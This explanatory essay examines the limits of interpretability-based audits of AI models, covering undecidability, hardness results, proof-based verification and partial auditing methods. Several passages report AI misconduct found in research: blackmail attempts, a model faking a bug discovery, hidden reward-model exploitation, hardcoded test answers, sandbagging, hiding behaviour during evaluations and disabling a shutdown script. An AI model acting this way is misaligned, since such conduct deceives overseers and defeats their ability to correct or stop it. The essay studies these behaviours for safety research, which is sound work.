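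For example, suppose feature A means "the test failed", feature B means "nobody will check this", and each is either 0 or 1. The model falsely reports that the test passed whenever this sum equals 1:

ReLU(A) − ReLU(A − B)

Suppose the test failed. If somebody will check, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, and the model reports honestly. If nobody will check, the sum is 1 − 0 = 1, and the model lies. A useful coding assistant needs both features, and neither is alarming. An auditor who switched on A in texts where B was inactive would see no effect, because the two terms cancel.

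An auditor can try all four combinations of two features, but with millions of features the auditor needs an argument that covers many combinations at once. Olah quotes a 2020 article in which he and his co-authors wrote that statements about small enough circuits "become questions of mathematical reasoning". Such statements cover much less than a model's overall behaviour, but the article suggests that researchers could, with enough effort, break claims about behaviour down into claims about circuits. Computer scientists have worked on a similar problem in ordinary software for about ninety years.

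### Programs whose parts are all on the page

An ordinary program meets the first four assumptions about as well as anything could. It consists of reusable instructions, they are all in the source code, and the programming language fixes what each one does. Even so, someone can understand every line and not know what the program will do. For example, a program could go through all positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and delete the user's files if it finds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. It would need only a few lines, and a beginner could explain each of them. The files are safe because no such numbers exist, which Pierre de Fermat asserted around 1637 and Andrew Wiles proved in 1994.

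In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a general result, now called Rice's theorem, about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. If an algorithm could do this, we could write a program that reads the text of any program, uses the algorithm to check whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, our program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible.

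Now suppose that someone has an algorithm, Checker, that can tell whether any program ever deletes a file. We could use it to find out whether a program Q stops on an input x:

1. We write a new program, R, that runs Q on x inside a simulation, where Q cannot touch any real files.
2. If the simulation finishes, R deletes a file.
3. We give R to Checker.

R deletes a file exactly when Q stops on x, so Checker would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable. Checker therefore cannot exist. For other properties, we replace the deletion with behaviour that has the property. If a program that runs forever and does nothing has the property, we use behaviour that lacks it instead.

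Checker fails even though it has the full text of R, so a more complete list of parts would not help. But the theorem only rules out a single method that works for every program. We can still prove that some programs are safe, and the proof is trivial for one that prints "hello" and stops.

So a classical architecture would not by itself give the auditor a guarantee. Turing machines, which read and write symbols according to fixed rules, are clear examples of classical systems. If the classicists were right about language models, and researchers recovered a model's entire program, including its built-in rules, the auditor would be in the same position as someone checking ordinary software.

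### Finite, but too large to search

Rice's theorem does not apply directly to a fixed, finite network, because a program can run forever but such a network performs a set number of calculations on its input and stops. If the input has a maximum length, there are finitely many inputs, and an auditor could in principle try them all. This is not feasible in practice, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 prompts of exactly 100 tokens.

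A better method might avoid trying every input, but there are limits to how well it could work. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, studied whether any permitted input can make a ReLU network produce a specified kind of output. They repaired flaws in earlier proofs that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is easy to check, but most computer scientists believe that no method can find one efficiently in every case. The problem remains NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

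The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Let each input be 1 for true or 0 for false. The network can compute "not x" as 1 − x, and "at least one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is true" as

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

This gives 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. If a puzzle has 200 such conditions, the network can compute each one and add up the results. The total reaches 200 only if the inputs meet every condition, so finding out whether the network can ever output 200 amounts to finding out whether the puzzle has a solution.

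If an output of 200 meant sabotage, an auditor who understood every part of this network might still be unable to say whether sabotage was possible. The network is otherwise ideal for an audit, since each condition has its own readable part, the list is complete, and the labels are correct in every context.

The difficulty comes from the nonlinear units. A ReLU either passes on its input or outputs zero, and once we fix which units do which, the rest of the problem is linear and a computer can solve it efficiently. Ten units give 1,024 cases to try, but 300 give about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem becomes tractable if the number of nonlinear units stays below a fixed limit.

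In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask a similar question: whether there is any text that a given transformer encoder accepts. An encoder reads a text and returns a result, such as whether it is spam. For one class of encoders that theorists often study, no algorithm can always answer the question if texts can have any length. Limiting the length makes the question decidable, and so does giving every number in the encoder a fixed number of bits. But even with a fixed number of bits, the problem can be NEXPTIME-hard. This is worse than NP-complete, because it is proven that no algorithm solves every case of a NEXPTIME-hard problem efficiently. Sälzer and colleagues left out models that also have a decoder, because those are so powerful that almost all such questions about them are undecidable.

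To check that deception features take no part in certain circuits, the auditor also has to find those circuits. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, prove that understanding circuits remains computationally hard even after many practical obstacles are removed, and that accepting an approximate answer does not avoid the difficulty. This matters beyond safety because many proposed uses of neural networks in science and society depend on whether researchers can find their circuits, as Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is more encouraging and presents an automated method for finding circuits with provable guarantees. Its circuits are locally minimal, meaning roughly that removing any one part would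 break them, although a smaller circuit might exist elsewhere in the network.

All these hardness results concern the worst case. Language models are not designed to encode logic puzzles, and an auditor's questions may be much easier than the hardest ones. The results also do not rule out methods that sometimes fail to give an answer. Programmers can prove things about software despite Rice's theorem because they can exploit the structure of a particular program.

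### Proofs that use an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried the same approach on neural networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers, from different random seeds, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. By examining the weights, they found that a model attends more to larger numbers, roughly 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and then copies the number it is attending to.

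They then used this explanation to prove lower limits on the models' accuracy. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, few enough for a computer to try them all. One shorter proof relies on the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters to the model, so it only has to check sequences that contain at most three different numbers. Others use more of the explanation and need even less computation. The researchers wrote 102 versions in total, including these:

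| Type of proof | Calculations needed | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every sequence | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Separating the model's main parts | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Using more of the explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. This supports the auditor, because knowing how the parts work together greatly reduced the computation needed for a proof about the whole.

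But the guarantees weaken quickly as the proofs get shorter, because a proof has to allow for the worst possible values of whatever the explanation leaves out. One of the short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of 61% with a careful treatment of these leftovers, but about 0.0003% with a cruder one.

Gross and colleagues expect this to be a central problem for larger models. Suppose a model has 1,000 components, and the explanation of each is off by at most 0.1. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total error is typically around 3. A proof that uses no information about how the errors combine has to allow for a total error of 100. So a description of a network that is good enough for most scientific purposes may still be useless for a proof.

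These guarantees are also about averages. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% leaves up to about 790,000 sequences unaccounted for, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong on average. The proof does not rule out that one of the unaccounted-for sequences triggers something dangerous.

The method may be more immediately useful for judging explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to convert an explanation obtained by any other method into a proof, then see how much accuracy the proof guarantees and how much computation it needs. An auditor could use this to compare several explanations of the same network.

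### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Proofs about ordinary software have recently become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Work like this used to take experts years. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

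The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to look for crashes. The researchers turned each test's expected result into a mathematical statement that the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them. Claude wrote proofs for 239 test programs, and the core of the Rocq proof checker verified them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

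These are worst-case guarantees, like the ones Olah wanted for AI models. They are possible because proofs can use a program's structure. Suppose a program copies a file into a block of memory with 100 places, using a counter to track the next free place. If the counter starts at 0 and the program stops copying when the counter reaches 100, the program never writes outside the block, whatever the file contains. Programmers write code with facts like this in mind. Training doesn't optimize for them, so researchers would have to discover similar facts about a network's activations and show that they hold for every input.

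The project also bears on Olah's doubt about whether people should rely on AI to audit AI, since they would have to trust the model doing the audit. Formal proofs make most of that trust unnecessary. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject any invalid proof. The checker is a small program, and people can examine it much more thoroughly than they can examine a language model.

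The proofs apply only to particular test programs, so they do not show that the libraries are secure in general. They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, a fixed amount of memory, and a program that does one thing at a time. Some cover code that Claude had first repaired, and Claude could not find proofs for some other programs. A program can also exit normally but give the wrong answer, and EconoTimes notes that the libraries may still have other bugs.

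Researchers are already removing some of these restrictions. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a Linux program from start to finish on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more common. In at least one case, Claude also proved more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression program, meets the published standard for its format.

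### What "never manipulates" would have to mean

The zlib proof was possible because somebody had already written down what zlib should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove, because a checked proof covers only its own model of the program and statement of the goal. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but notes that people use "formally verified" to mean different things and that software described this way can still have bugs.

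Gross and colleagues' method also requires a precise rule for scoring the model's answers. It can give guarantees about any kind of performance that such a rule can measure. The rule was easy to write for their models, where the correct answer is the largest of the four numbers, but nobody has a comparable rule for manipulation.

A rule based only on the model's words would not work. "There are only two rooms left at this price" is useful information if it is true and the customer wants a room. If the hotel is half empty, the same sentence pressures the customer to decide quickly. A precise definition would therefore have to describe the hotel, the customer and perhaps the model's reasons for mentioning the rooms. "No crash" is much simpler to define because it depends only on the state of the machine.

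The auditor could define a manipulative reply as one that a second AI model rates as manipulative, then try to prove that no prompt up to a certain length produces such a reply. That claim is precise, but any manipulative reply that the second model failed to detect would count as safe.

With a complete list of features, the auditor could instead define the property in terms of the model's internal states. They could try to prove, for example, that the model never asserts a claim while its feature for "this claim is false" is active. This is close to what Elhage and colleagues had in mind, and such a proof would be valuable if anyone could produce it. But the rule would forbid the model from writing a liar's dialogue in a novel. It would also allow the model to mislead people with carefully chosen true statements, or through habits that no feature represents. The auditor could add exceptions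 and rules, but a proof checker could not verify that the result was a good definition of manipulation.

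## Audits that do not need a complete list

Smith ended his case against the strong feature hypothesis by distinguishing existence proofs from exhaustive guarantees. Researchers can prove that a model represents something worrying by finding one example, but to guarantee that it represents nothing else of that kind, they have to know what the rest of the model contains.

Most audits that researchers carry out aim for something between the two, with weaker guarantees than an enumerative audit but also weaker assumptions.

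### Finding one worrying representation

The least demanding goal is to detect when a model represents something that its output doesn't reveal. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, does this with the J-lens. The J-lens lists the words whose directions are most active at a given point in a text. If any of those words look alarming, researchers can remove their directions and see whether the model behaves differently.

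In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email, where it read that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down that day. Before the model had written anything, its internal directions for words such as "leverage" and "threatening" became active, but so did those for "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and in 71% of them its written reasoning described the situation as a test. The researchers then removed the directions for a few dozen words and word fragments related to tests and simulations. Mentions of a test fell to 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7%. So the model had a tendency to blackmail that did not appear while it suspected a test, although it still refused on ethical grounds in most runs.

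The same study revisited evaluations from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model failed to find a bug it had been asked to look for, and decided to insert a fake bug and present it as a discovery. "Panic" became active as the model changed its plan, and "fake" became active before the model had written any word related to deception.

To draw conclusions like these, the auditor has to identify only a few parts correctly, and can check their labels by removing them. A reading that finds nothing wrong is much weaker evidence. Anthropic's researchers don't claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through the J-lens directions, and they suggest that a sufficiently practised bad habit might bypass them, as we would expect if the habit were tacit.

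### Searching for a known kind of problem

A search that finds no problem is informative only if it would probably have found one that was there. Researchers can estimate that probability by planting problems in models and counting how often auditors find them.

Developers often train language models using reward models, which are separate models that score answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also started exploiting flaws it had only read about, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective of giving answers that reward models score highly, not just a few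 separate habits.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies. The first three discovered the objective using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, searches through the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team failed, but since it lacked both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more. The data may have been unusually helpful because it contained documents describing the flaws the model was exploiting. If a model picked up a bad objective by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

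Human teams can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, including constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and then two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing, which made 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

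The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The most useful additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another AI write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped on some models but never matched the best prompting tools. Steering the models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the agent wasted time on the models' false reports of their own faults.

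Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in particular cases. On one version of a model biased against AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, though three other tools reached 14 or 15. Another model wrote the tests' expected answers into its code and presented the results as genuine solutions. An autoencoder found a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and missed the behaviour. Proponents of the enumerative audit hoped that anyone reading a complete list would notice the troubling entry, but here the agent had the entry and didn't see why it mattered. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might have done better.

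A measured detection rate lets an auditor say how much a clean result should reassure us. If the chance of a problem beforehand is p, the method detects it with probability d, and there are no false alarms, the chance that the problem is present after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 10%. With a detection rate of 58%, a clean result lowers p to about 4.5%. On the hardest group of models in *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2%, and at that rate a clean result lowers p only to 8.0%. An auditor doesn't know which group a real model resembles. The agent was also told that every model had something to find, so its success rate doesn't measure how it would treat a harmless one.

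Good prompting tools need none of the five assumptions because they never look inside the model. They rely instead on the assumption that planted problems resemble natural ones. Prompting also has limits. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

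### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Auditors sometimes have a version of the model from before a particular stage of training. They can then look for what changed and ignore everything the two versions share. For example, both versions may have features for deception because both can follow a crime novel. The auditor needs to explain only why one version uses those features more.

Anthropic's researchers compared four stages of a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. The first was an ordinary baseline. The second came after training on invented documents about ways to cheat, the third after further training on programming tasks, during which the model learned to cheat often, and the fourth after safety training. The researchers gave all four the same 40 harmless programming requests, such as writing a function to check credit card numbers, and forced each reply to begin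 with "I". They counted how often words like "fake", "fraud" and "secretly" appeared among the ten most active J-lens directions.

These words hardly ever appeared in the baseline. They were common in the second version, became more common after the programming practice, and became less common after safety training without disappearing. The first increase came before any practice at cheating, so the words may partly reflect what the model had read about itself, which makes the results harder to interpret. They also appeared only on programming requests, so an auditor who had tried other subjects would have missed them.

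In a similar test on the model from the hidden-objectives study, "reward" or "bias" appeared among the 25 most active words even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in a baseline without the planted objective. However, the researchers already knew the objective, so they knew which words to count.

Comparing a model before and after training also works when the training is much broader. When a user mentioned having taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, words such as "dangerous" became active in a finished assistant while it was still reading the message. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the active words were about pain, whether the dose was dangerous or normal.

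An auditor who compares two versions of a model must assume that a direction means the same thing in both, and will miss any problem the versions share. Comparison may also look more powerful in experiments than it is in practice. Sheshadri and colleagues report that Minder and colleagues found an AI agent could identify the subject of a model's extra training much better by comparing activations than by prompting. But Minder and colleagues also found that narrow training changes a small, easily readable part of the model, and ordinary training may spread its effects more widely.

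### Measuring how much a list explains

An auditor with an incomplete list could at least report how incomplete it is. One way is to choose things the model clearly knows about and count how many have an atom. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own atoms in Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet. This measure is easy to understand, but it covers only the items someone thought to check, and a borough without its own atom might still be represented by a combination of other atoms.

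A broader test is to replace the model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and check how well the model still predicts text. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used measures of this kind for much of 2024. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, the team concluded that it had learned little from them about whether autoencoders were useful. A perfect score would be wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what researchers could do with a score that was better but still imperfect.

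Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, proposes a stricter test in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers would write an explanation of when each feature is active, predict the activations from the explanations alone, and run the model using those predictions. If the model still performed well, the explanations would have captured what it needed. Gao wrote in late 2025 that all existing methods scored "precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers could think of, so the field had to use weaker ones.

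Even a high score would be an average. If a model behaves dangerously in one conversation in 10,000, an explanation that omits this behaviour entirely could still account for 99.99% of conversations. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in 2025 that he hoped picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other safeguards, but these figures have the same problem. If a monitor misses a concept at random one time in ten, it will miss five separate uses of that concept only once in 100,000 cases. But if the concept is among the 10% that the monitor never picks up, checking more times doesn't help. Dictionaries of different sizes tend to fail on the same words, so it would be unwise to assume that the misses are random.

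### Reading off beliefs and goals

Chalmers, whose 1990 experiment turned active sentences into passive ones, thinks auditors need to know more than which concepts are active in a model. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active because the model is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, since believing that a war has started is very different from wanting one to start. Philosophers call states such as believing and wanting propositional attitudes, and Chalmers calls the search for them in AI systems propositional interpretability.

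Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that records a system's attitudes, such as its beliefs and goals, as they occur. In his example, a chess program's log would record its goal of winning, its 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, its goal of making that move, and then the move. A log of everything a system believes may be impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests recording only the active attitudes, or only the most important ones, or letting people search for attitudes that meet some criterion.

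Researchers can already check a network for particular propositions without a complete list of its features. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes on the activations of the Othello network to read the state of each square, for example whether there was a black piece on e4. When they changed the activations so that the probe read "white" instead of "black", the network chose moves that suited a white piece. This is good evidence that the network used the information, but the researchers had to decide beforehand which propositions to look for. They also needed to know the true state of the board to train the probes. Nobody has similar labels for a language model's goals, and Chalmers thinks it is unclear how to extend probes from beliefs to goals without them.

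Sparse autoencoders can find concepts nobody was looking for, but they mostly don't show which proposition a concept belongs to. Propositional probes can show this for a few simple relations. A model's written reasoning is in full sentences and sometimes includes the model's goals, but it is often inaccurate and leaves a lot out.

Propositional interpretability avoids two of the five assumptions. Like Clark and Egan, Chalmers doesn't think that each belief or goal needs its own part of the system. The approach also helps with sufficiency, because a system will generally do what it believes will achieve its goals. We can therefore predict more from a log of goals and beliefs than from a list of features. But the prediction fails if the log omits an important goal, so a guarantee would still need a complete log. It would also need a theory of which computations amount to which attitudes, and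 Chalmers says that philosophers don't yet have a complete one.

### Building models that are easier to take apart

All these methods analyze a model that has already been trained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained models whose weights were nearly all zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections, which made it difficult for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

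The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the network held at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Performance on a task dropped sharply when they removed its circuit and kept everything else, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

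The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two. It averages the signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text, and the model outputs two if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A list inside another list has two opening brackets, so over ten tokens the average is 0.2 and the model correctly outputs two. Over 40 tokens the average is only 0.05, so the model should wrongly output one. The researchers predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit, and both the complete model and ordinary models of similar ability made it on long lists.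 This is useful to an auditor because understanding the circuit revealed a failure that nobody had designed a test for.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. More complex circuits still contained neurons with several functions. The researchers tried to explain ordinary models by training a sparse model alongside one and learning to translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. A second test of this kind had a weaker effect.

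In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reported that people could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in an ordinary model. An auditor could therefore list every weight in such a model but explain only some of them.

The table compares the six kinds of audit.

| Kind of audit | What a good result supports | Which of the five assumptions it needs |
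|---|---|---|
| Finding one representation | The model represents this and it affects some behaviour | Composition and independence, for that part only |
| Searching for a known problem | The method finds planted examples at a measured rate | None if it uses only prompts |
| Comparing two versions | Training made this representation stronger or weaker | Composition and independence, for the parts that changed |
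| Measuring coverage | The list accounts for this share of behaviour on ordinary text | Composition, for the share explained |
| Reading beliefs and goals | The model has these beliefs or goals | Independence for each entry, and completeness and sufficiency for a guarantee |
| Training sparse models | This circuit produces this behaviour on this task | Composition, separateness and independence within the circuit, all of which training encourages |

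### Why a partial audit can work

Studying one part of a network is worthwhile only if the parts don't all strongly affect one another. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon described a large class of systems that meet this condition. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible compared with the interactions within them.

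His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Suppose one room has two cubicles of equal size at 30 and 20 degrees, and the room next door has two at 14 and 10. Within an hour or so, the first room settles at about 25 degrees and the second at about 12. We can predict this for each room while ignoring the other. Over several days, heat leaks through the wall and both rooms approach 18.5 degrees. To predict a room's temperature over this longer period, we need only the average temperature of the other room, not that of each cubicle in it.

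Researchers can measure near-decomposability, a middle position between full holism and the view that parts are independent. The four main components of the quotation mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six main components of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace that circuit without examples of the task.

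In Anthropic's workspace study, researchers disabled the 1% of a large model's attention heads (the components that move information between words) that were best at relaying J-lens directions. The model then reported a concept they had inserted into its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%. Its first choice for the next token changed only 5% of the time, compared with 2% when they disabled other heads. This is some evidence that these heads matter much more for reporting inserted concepts than for predicting ordinary text, and that an auditor could study the two abilities partly separately.

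But Simon's separation is temporary. If 5% of predictions change, about 50 will change over 1,000 tokens, and when the model is writing the text, each change can affect everything after it. An audit of single replies may therefore miss problems that build up while an agent works for hours. An attacker can also look for an unusual input on which a normally weak connection matters. Simon expected near-decomposability in living things because complex systems evolve much faster when they can be assembled from stable smaller ones. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so his reason doesn't obviously apply to AI models.

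### How much understanding to aim for

In late 2025, DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to solving particular safety problems. The team had expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to be more reliable on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. It still valued autoencoders for discovering things nobody expected, but found that building a targeted dataset worked better when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

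*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example from another audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without a complete account of the model. Features from autoencoders did no better than this simple direction. Nanda used the case to argue that researchers should measure progress on concrete tasks connected to safety.

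Sometimes the team didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished some maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, in which it seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutting down did, it always complied.

Gao thinks it would be a mistake to give up on full understanding. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values, which can mislead a programmer who would find several wrong assumptions at once with a proper debugger. He also argues that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may be very different. He points to progress since 2022, when a well-known circuit included more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels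 each, or over 1,500 channels. His team's circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in models trained to be sparse.

A commenter on Gao's essay replied that full understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb too much of the world's detail for any person to keep in mind. Someone who looked up only the details relevant to each question would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Another commenter defended ambitious work, arguing that developers who train models against a simple warning signal may teach them to hide it, while a deeper understanding might be harder for models to evade.

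DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should pursue basic science, and disagrees mainly about how many. It thinks too many are drawn to such work because they enjoy it. A critic answered that nobody could have predicted the benefits of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries, so researchers who demand a clear path to usefulness may miss the most important ones. Gao concedes that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible. He thinks that by improving its current measures, the field could reach the milestone of an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018.
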